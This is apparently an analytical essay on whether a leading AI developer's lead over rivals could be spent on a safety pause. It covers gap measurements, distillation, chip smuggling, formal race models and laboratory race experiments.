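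The next step is to find when the leader reached the follower's present level. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By the time of Raschka's comparison 29 days later, the gap had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. It grew because nobody released a better open-weight model, and it will shrink suddenly when somebody does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

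The leader has rarely released a model with exactly the follower's score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the gap anyway. An evaluator can use the leader's next model above the follower's score, which makes the gap look too short, or the next one below, which makes it look too long. The third option, which CAISI uses, is to draw smooth trend lines through both sets of models and measure the distance between them. Raschka uses the first proprietary model that matched or beat the follower, so his figures are probably a little low.

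The choice of tests matters more. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's were six months apart.

All these methods measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader planning a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is a different number if the two are progressing at different speeds. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task a model can complete. This means closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, since the length they could handle was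 doubling every 5.5 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4). For open models, it was doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the closed models' present level in 3.9 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 3.1 months, so the leader would have over a month less for a pause than the 4.4-month estimate suggests.

Unreleased models add more uncertainty. If the leader has a model for *a* months before releasing it, and the follower has its own for *b* months, the true lead is the measured lead plus *a* minus *b*. If the measured lead is three months and each company might hold a model back for up to three months, the true lead could be anywhere from zero to six months. The leader knows *a* but has to guess *b*. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro had a small *b*, because Moonshot presented the model 12 days before publishing its weights. Counted to the presentation, the gap was 52 days instead of 64.

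### Three months that contain thirty

Automated AI research changes what a month of lead is worth. If a company's progress speeds up tenfold, it makes thirty months of ordinary progress in three calendar months. (This would take more than ten times as many researchers, since experiments also need chips.)

Suppose a leader reaches that speed three months before its follower. When the follower gets there, the leader is thirty months of ordinary progress ahead, about twice the largest gap Epoch has recorded between the United States and China. The leader's models may now be able to do things the follower's can't do at all, such as breaking into the follower's computers or designing much better weapons. A three-month lead at this speed matters far more than one did in 2023.

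The lead is also much more frightening to lose. Suppose automated research makes the leader's progress ten times faster than usual, and the leader then pauses for four months because it thinks it is four months ahead. If the follower is only three months behind, it reaches the same speed after three months and gains ten months of ordinary progress on the leader in the fourth. Without automated research, the same mistake would have put the leader one month behind. Each further week of pausing puts it about two more months of ordinary progress behind, and it may not find out that it has fallen behind until the follower releases something.

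The measurements disagree so much that a leader could easily misjudge its lead by a month. A cautious leader would therefore plan to spend much less than its estimated lead. Such an error does less harm if the pause comes before research speeds up, because a month then amounts to only a month of progress at the normal pace. However, Greenblatt and Larsen expect a late pause to produce more useful safety work.

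### Theft and distillation

A leader can also lose its lead without pausing. Aschenbrenner worried that somebody would steal the weights or the main ideas behind them. The best recent evidence that leaders share this worry is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei wrote was mainly to improve the company's alignment work and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay, but a company would hardly delay a model to improve security if it thought its existing protection was good enough.

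There is less public evidence of actual theft of weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, gives specific examples of chip smuggling and distillation but none of stolen weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

Distillation is much better documented, although a lot of the evidence comes from American companies, which have a commercial interest in stopping it. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions on American models and collect their answers. The paper also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" that Chinese AI companies depend on, and a former researcher at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said companies use it as a shortcut instead of building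 their own supply of training data.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at web design than at hacking. A follower can copy only the answers it can get from the leader's models. CAISI and its British counterpart tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on, so there is less hacking to copy. Moonshot may also have put more work into web design.

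A leader can protect itself against distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private. But this makes stealing the weights more attractive, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

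Chinese companies don't always need to smuggle chips, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, uses projections by the think tank Institute for Progress to compare how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If every further tenfold advantage is worth the same, going from 31 to 10 shortens the lead by about half that, or six to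 twelve months. This estimate is rough, because the ratios count the chips that each country adds in one year, not all the chips it has. But it suggests that the United States could lose as much time to smuggling as its whole measured lead.

### Hidden progress, new methods and several rivals

Leaders also have to worry about rivals' work that they can't see. The Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than most American officials expected, and some formal models of races include hidden capabilities to account for this kind of surprise. In AI, rivals' progress may be getting harder to follow. Anthropic writes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models proprietary. American companies do this too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself.

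Even a leader that can see everything its rivals are doing can fall behind if one of them finds a better method. The most important new method of recent years was reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index then advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

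DeepSeek caught up with the new method quickly. Raschka puts R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, 130 days behind the frontier at its release on 20 January 2025, which is the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. The method reduced the American lead even though an American company had found it. One likely reason is that early gains from a new method take fairly little compute, so having more chips matters less at first.

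A follower could find the next such method first. According to Epoch's figures, American companies made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, so this hasn't yet put China in the lead. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments. If so, the leader should worry most about being overtaken by other American companies, which have similar resources.

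Having several rivals makes all these dangers worse. Suppose a leader has four rivals, and each has a 15% chance of overtaking it during a pause. If the chances are independent, there is about a 48% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.85⁴). They aren't independent, because AI companies share methods and hire each other's staff, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 15%.

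Protection against one rival may also do nothing about the others. Tighter export controls could hold back Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they would not slow Google. An agreement among American companies could restrain Google, but it would not bind the Chinese companies.

### The case that leads are safer than they feel

Followers that depend on copying the leader should slow down when the leader does, and some evidence suggests that Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. Alexander estimated that the American advantage in computing power, which he put at about ten to one, should produce a lead of one to two years, but Epoch found an average gap of only seven months. Copying is an obvious possible explanation for the difference of five to seventeen months, along with skilled researchers and smuggled chips. Anthropic thinks that shutting off both distillation and illicit access to chips could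 produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the same as Alexander's estimate.

If this is right, a pause would shrink the leader's lead by less than the length of the pause. But the follower may not slow down right away, because it can keep learning from models that are already public.

The argument is also weaker for the top American companies, which do much more of their own research. If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI would lose a source of ideas and some competitive pressure, but it could carry on with its own plans.

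The American advantage in chips is a better reason for confidence, at least about China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also can't make advanced memory chips in large numbers, and its companies have much less money to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

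A large advantage in chips would help the leader even after its model weights were stolen, because the thief would need chips to run them. If AI systems are doing the research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many artificial researchers. The theft would still close the gap between the models, but the leader would probably start pulling ahead again. Aschenbrenner's fear that a less careful thief would come out ahead is most plausible if the thief has plenty of chips or the leader has stopped to do safety work.

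Alexander's main argument was about safety laws. The bills under discussion in 2025 mostly asked large AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the testing might cost $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would raise the total to perhaps 1% of the cost of training, and he allowed another 1% for future laws. Spending 2% on compliance would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. At his rate for converting computing power into time, that is a loss of three to six days.

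Some of these rules might make the lead more secure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Many safety advocates also want chips to include location-tracking technology, which would make smuggling harder.

Alexander's argument is convincing as an answer to people who oppose basic testing because of China, but it has little bearing on spending a lead. A four-month pause could shorten a lead by four months, at least twenty times the delay from the laws he discussed. A leader can easily absorb the delay from the laws and still be right to worry about the pause.

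### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* expresses more concern. It argues that the United States and its allies are in a very strong position and mainly have to avoid "squandering" it. It describes two ways the next two years could go.

In the first scenario, the US government stops most chip smuggling, closes the loophole for rented chips and makes distillation much harder. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China doesn't match the important new abilities released that year until 2029 or 2030. This gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, and more influence when they negotiate with China about safety.

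In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open and relaxes its controls on chips. Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Because China also adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, it may gain more from slightly worse models. Anthropic expects such a close race to harm safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

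Anthropic and Alexander agree that selling advanced chips to China could waste the American lead. Alexander cited a calculation by the Institute for Progress that direct sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. Using the same conversion as before, a fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months, compared with a few days for the safety laws. The main difference is that Alexander wanted to show how much room there was for safety rules, while Anthropic wanted to show how quickly that room could disappear.

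The bad scenario is already fairly close to reality, since Epoch and Raschka measured a gap of a few months in 2026. The good scenario would require a lead near or above 14 months, the longest Epoch recorded between 2023 and 2025. The United States doesn't yet have a long lead in models, so the advantage it could squander is mostly in chips.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. The paper may still be right about chips, but this is a reason to look carefully at what Anthropic wants the lead for. It asks the government to close the loopholes, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, but it doesn't recommend slowing down. The paper argues that a long lead would reduce the pressure to skip safety work, which is plausible. But in its good scenario, American companies are still releasing much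 more capable models in 2028 and their lead is still growing, so they can hardly be spending much of it.

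## What do models of races predict a leader will do?

Formal models of races differ on whether a bigger lead produces more safety. In the best-known model of an AI race it does, mainly because the leader has no other use for its lead. In some newer models, a bigger lead makes little difference or even makes the leader less willing to slow down.

### Patent races

Economists first studied such questions in patent races, where the first company to finish takes the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can end the race. Suppose two equally good companies can see each other's progress, and research advances predictably. A company one day behind knows that the leader can match any effort it makes. It would spend a lot of money and still finish second, so it gives up. The leader can then work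 at whatever pace it would choose without a rival.

This changes if the follower has a chance of leapfrogging the leader, for example through a lucky discovery. The follower then has a reason to keep going, and the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. AI looks more like this second case, since the record on Epoch's index has changed hands every three or four months.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races that depend partly on luck. They found that rivals try hardest when they are level and ease off as the gap grows, though the leader still works harder than the follower. So a large lead gives the leader some slack.

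But neither model includes safety. In both, a leader that relaxes just spends less on research. An AI company in that position could spend the savings on alignment, but it could also cut its prices or develop another product. Patent-race theory therefore supports only the first half of the claim, that a big enough lead gives a company room to be careful.

### A model in which the lead buys safety

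Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of an AI race that includes safety. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
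- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It prefers defeat as long as

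*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its precautions at Δ/*e*, the highest level that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader chooses complete safety.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
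| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A lead of 0.1 means the follower could catch up by giving up a tenth of the full range of safety, so we can't convert these leads into months. In the formula, halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, because a follower that doesn't much mind losing won't take big risks to win.

The leader in this model uses its whole advantage to improve safety because it has nothing else to use it for. It earns no revenue during the race and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether a real leader would choose safety over profit or military power.

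In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) reached a similar result for subsidies. If a government makes computing power sufficiently cheaper for one developer than for its rivals, that developer can afford both to win and to be very safe.

### What the teams know about each other

In the Armstrong model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities or their own. With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own, and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, it is 42%.

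A team that knows nothing has to set its precautions for an average race. A well-informed leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but it skips many precautions when the race is close, and small gaps are more common than large ones. Under full information, the risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

This result may depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied less decisive races, in which a small advantage improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They found that public information was less risky than private information except when races were highly decisive. With public information, rivals who learn that they are close may cut their precautions, but those who learn that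 they are far apart may compete less.

A leader that learns its rival is one month behind will probably become less careful if a small advantage in capability would decide the whole outcome. The news matters less if customers would keep buying from both companies.

### The follower that gambles

A team in the Armstrong model has no option to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two rival countries decide in each period whether to deploy a dangerous technology or wait until they understand it better. Each country is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, deployment is completely safe. A disaster is worse for both countries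 than losing the race.

A gap is safer than a tie if the follower waits, which it does when enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to have much chance of winning. But if enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance, the follower gambles on it. The race then becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it can deploy something equally powerful at less risk.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner level with the leader doesn't want to risk being caught cheating, one far behind gives up, and one in between takes a shortcut. Chinese AI companies are probably in between, since they are only months behind and have capable models. If so, a somewhat bigger American lead could make the race more dangerous, although a very big one would make it safer.

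If the leader expects the follower to gamble, it may also become less patient and deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

Safety research can backfire in this model too. In one example with low enmity, both countries hold back from using the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. So a leader that spends its lead on making a dangerous system slightly safer may only persuade everyone to use it. This problem goes away once safety research has made the technology safe enough.

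### The leader that waits to be caught

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances by itself at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is further along than safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

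The outcome depends on an "effective hazard," which summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they can't sustain a slowdown.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.
- In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and what happens depends on what each company expects of the other.

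Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs, so either outcome is possible. The leader starts level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it races, its expected profit is 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety research, the follower races until it draws level. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader gets only 0.340 and would have done better to race. If both companies instead stay at the safe speed, the leader gets 0.370.

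So the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up. If it does slow down, it gives up its entire lead. Slowing for a while and then racing again to stay in front does no better in this example.

Surprisingly, a larger lead can make the leader race rather than slow down. If it starts 0.4 ahead instead of 0.1, the same formulas give it only 0.339 for slowing down, while racing still gives it 0.345. The company races if its lead is above about 0.29, assuming that the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. The reward for slowing down is a long, safe and profitable period for both companies, which starts only once the follower has caught up. A leader that is further ahead waits longer for this reward and loses more of its advantage in the meantime.

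This effect occurs only in the middle range of danger. If the danger is high enough, the leader slows down however far ahead it is. In the model, the leader can wait for safety research to progress but can't speed it up by moving people to it. A real leader that could use the time to make progress on alignment would have a stronger reason to slow down.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose nobody can see a model until its developer releases it, six months after building it. If both companies have agreed to go at half speed, one could secretly go at full speed and be three months ahead before the other found out. In the middle range of danger, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay between building and release is short enough.

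This seems to contradict the Armstrong model, where knowing more makes teams less safe. But teams in that model choose once and can't react to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can punish a rival for speeding up, so it matters how soon the company notices.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists studied companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each company is too slow to notice that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, even though each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each also has too little trust that the other is rational, racing until a disaster is the only possible outcome.

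### How hard the prize pulls

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantified the pressure to race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three equal companies during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe in which all three companies would lose everything.

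| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The first row contains the model's assumptions, and the other rows contain its results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. When Gan lowered the starting risk to 25%, a common rule still reduced it to about 4%.

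In the model, a racing company delays one more month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly risks, by at least 0.083. If a common rule delays every company, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The thresholds differ partly because each racing company counts only a third of the risk that its speed creates. Most of the difference, though, arises because a company that delays alone improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize, while a common delay leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

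Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one company almost entirely stops capability research, its rivals cut the share of their computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction from putting all three under the same rule. The rivals' response is mildly encouraging, since they slow down instead of speeding up, presumably because they have one fewer serious competitor.

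All the companies in this model start level, so it doesn't directly test what a leader would do. But we can use Gan's prize formula to estimate how much a head start would weaken the pull of the prize. For a company three months ahead of two level rivals, the pull is only about 1% weaker than if all three were level. At one year it is about 16% weaker, and at two years it is about half as strong. If this is roughly right, a two-year lead would relieve much of the pressure, but no company has one, and the leads that American companies have over each other barely reduce it.

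*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market exceeds a critical size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more companies also shifts resources from safety to speed. A company far ahead of several rivals might therefore be in a worse position than one with a smaller lead over a single rival.

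### "A less careful rival would win"

Leaders who keep going often justify it morally by saying that if they slow down, somebody less careful will build the dangerous system instead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, presents a version of this argument as the usual answer to students who ask why anybody is still building such systems.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which fear of coming second leads everyone to deploy too early, however terrible the possible catastrophe. This can happen, for instance, if a rival would take exactly the same risk anyway. The leader then can't prevent the catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its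 decision.

The argument is much weaker if the rival's behaviour depends on the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American leader that races because it expects China to race could help make that expectation come true.

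The argument also depends on who suffers from a rival's carelessness. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer bears the risk of its own shortcuts. A careful developer could lose the race to it but wouldn't be harmed by its accident. But most people who worry about misaligned AI think the accident would affect everyone.

A leader that accepts all these assumptions still has to compare the danger of being overtaken with the benefit of slowing down. Suppose, for illustration, that AI development has an 80% chance of ending well for people if the leader keeps its speed, and a 60% chance if a rival overtakes it. Slowing down raises the 80% to 90%, but only if the leader stays in front. If *p* is the chance that slowing down lets a rival overtake, the overall chance of success is

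90(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 90 − 30*p* percent.

This is better than 80% only if *p* is below one third. More generally, suppose that, compared with keeping its speed, a leader that slows gains *a* points if it stays ahead and loses *b* points if it is overtaken. Slowing is then better when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Now suppose that these numbers are correct, and that the true chance of being overtaken is 25%. Slowing down gives an 82.5% chance of success, so it is the right choice. A leader with mistaken beliefs may still refuse:

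| What the leader believes | *a* | *b* | Slows if *p* is below | Decision at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct numbers | 10 | 20 | 33% | Slow down |
| A rival's success would be only 40% likely | 10 | 40 | 20% | Continue |
| Its own success is already 95% likely | 5 at most | 35 | 12.5% at most | Continue |
| Slowing adds only 2 points | 2 | 20 | 9% | Continue |
| Slowing adds only 2 points, and a rival's success would be only 40% likely | 2 | 40 | 5% | Continue |

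The leader in the last row would almost always continue, because a company with several capable rivals will rarely put its chance of being overtaken below 5%. A leader that sees no benefit in slowing down would continue even if nobody could catch it.

If a leader is overconfident in its own safety and thinks it is already 95% likely to succeed, it sees little to gain from more caution and a lot to lose from letting a rival win. Two companies may also each race because they believe a win by the other would be much worse, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

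A leader can also make defeat less bad by publishing its safety work. If this raises the chance of success under its rival from 60% to 70%, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. A leader worried about less careful rivals therefore has a reason to share safety research as well as a reason to hurry.

### When does a bigger lead mean more safety?

A bigger lead clearly means more safety if the leader cares only about winning, winning ends the race, and the follower would rather lose than gamble. A leader far enough ahead then loses nothing by being careful. All three conditions hold in the Armstrong model when the gap is large.

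The first two are mostly false in today's commercial race. Each improvement brings in customers, and there is always another model to build, so a company with a longer lead can keep making money from it. Gan's formula suggests that even a one-year lead would leave most of the pressure in place. The third depends on how much the follower hates losing and how capable it is, so we can't tell whether it is true just by measuring the lead.

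The Armstrong model may become more realistic if AI approaches a point where one company or country could gain a permanent advantage. The leader would then have less reason to want a wide margin, since a narrow win would be enough. Aschenbrenner's argument for spending the lead is about a moment like this. But losing would also be much worse, so enmity would probably rise. Because the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, if the trailing country comes to see defeat as twice as bad, the leader needs twice the lead to be equally careful.

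Even a leader that is far ahead may keep racing for moral reasons, since those reasons depend on what it believes about itself and its rivals. Most of these models assume that everyone judges the risks correctly. Experiments and war games can at least show how often real people do.

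## How do people who are ahead behave in experiments and war games?

In laboratory races, people who are ahead sometimes ease off, but there is little evidence that a lead makes risk-takers careful. War games about AI are more discouraging. In 43 plays of one game, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. But most of the leads in these studies were small or easy to lose, so the results are weaker evidence of how a leader who is years ahead would behave.

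### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closest to testing the question directly. They recruited people online, put them in pairs, and asked each person to play a company in a technology race. It worked like this:

- In each round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, worth one step forward, and an Unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps.
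- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending.
- Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, the players split it.
- An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did.
- The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser faced no such risk.

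These rules allow a player to spend a lead. Suppose someone in the 90% version has made four Unsafe moves in five rounds and is one step ahead. If the race ends after the sixth round and this player wins, another Unsafe move makes the chance of a setback 75% (90% × 5/6). A Safe move makes it 60% (90% × 4/6) and leaves the player half a step ahead even if the rival plays Unsafe. So the leader can give up half of the lead to raise the chance of keeping the prize from 25% to 40%.

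The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. In the 90% version, a winner who played that way had about an even chance of losing everything. In a 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing their first results, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk, but much less than one might expect.

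The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, came from an exploratory analysis the researchers ran after their planned tests had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the finding.

### Did being ahead make players more careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how much different factors changed the odds of an Unsafe move. A 75% chance of an Unsafe move, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. The factors included the player's lead in steps, the player's own last move and the rival's last move.

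When both players had just played Safe, the coefficient for the lead was −0.296, so each step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (e^−0.296 ≈ 0.74). A player with a 58% chance of playing Unsafe when level would have a 51% chance when one step ahead.

This result is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048). It comes from a version of the analysis that controls for whether the player's first move was Unsafe. In the other full version, without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

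The effect also disappeared for players whose own last move was Unsafe. For them, the analysis adds 0.466 to the coefficient, which turns −0.296 into +0.170. The evidence for this difference (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the calming effect itself. Adding up the published coefficients in the same way gives all four cases:

| What happened in the last round | Effect of each step ahead on the odds of an Unsafe move |
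| --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| The player was Safe, the rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| The player was Unsafe, the rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

The last three figures are rough and may not differ reliably from zero, but they make it hard to accept the paper's general claim that being ahead reduces Unsafe play. In the simpler analyses, which don't separate the four cases, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, though this effect was not significant. Winners also tended to play Unsafe more often than losers.

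That last fact is partly built into the game, since a player can only get ahead by making more Unsafe moves than the rival, so everyone in front had raced at some point. A lead may have helped players who had returned to Safe moves keep making them. There is no sign that it made the others stop racing, which a frontrunner would have to do to spend its lead on alignment. If AI companies behave similarly, a longer lead would make a careful company a little more careful but would not restrain one that got ahead by cutting corners.

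The lead itself may have had no effect. Some people like to race, and they will get ahead and keep racing. The analysis can't fully separate this from the effect of being ahead, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as causal.

The rival's last move mattered much more than the lead. In the simpler analyses, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. A leader that sees its rival racing may therefore race too, even when it is some distance ahead.

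The stakes in the experiment were tiny compared with a real AI race, with total bonuses capped at £5. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster with misaligned AI could hurt everyone. A real leader would therefore have more reason to be careful, but also more reason to fear a careless rival, which could push it to go faster.

Players also had no way to invest in safety research. A Safe move meant going slower, and players could work out in advance how much it would reduce the risk. A company that pauses for four months can't know how much safer its models will be at the end. In this respect the players' decision was easier than a real leader's, but many still chose to race.

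### Patent races in the laboratory

Giving some players a head start is a better way to test the effect of a lead. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did this in a laboratory race where players chose how much to invest in research. Players invested most when level, less when ahead, and least when behind. This fits Harris and Vickers' theory of patent races.

An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), gave that theory much less support. It tested the Harris and Vickers model directly and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as the theory predicted. A wider gap also did not turn the race into a monopoly, where the follower more or less gives up.

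If followers keep trying, a leader has less room to relax than the theory implies. But the two experiments' results differ on how hard followers try. Kassab and Xie's results suggest that a leader has some slack, but neither the theory nor the experiments can show whether it would use that slack for safety.

### Disk drives

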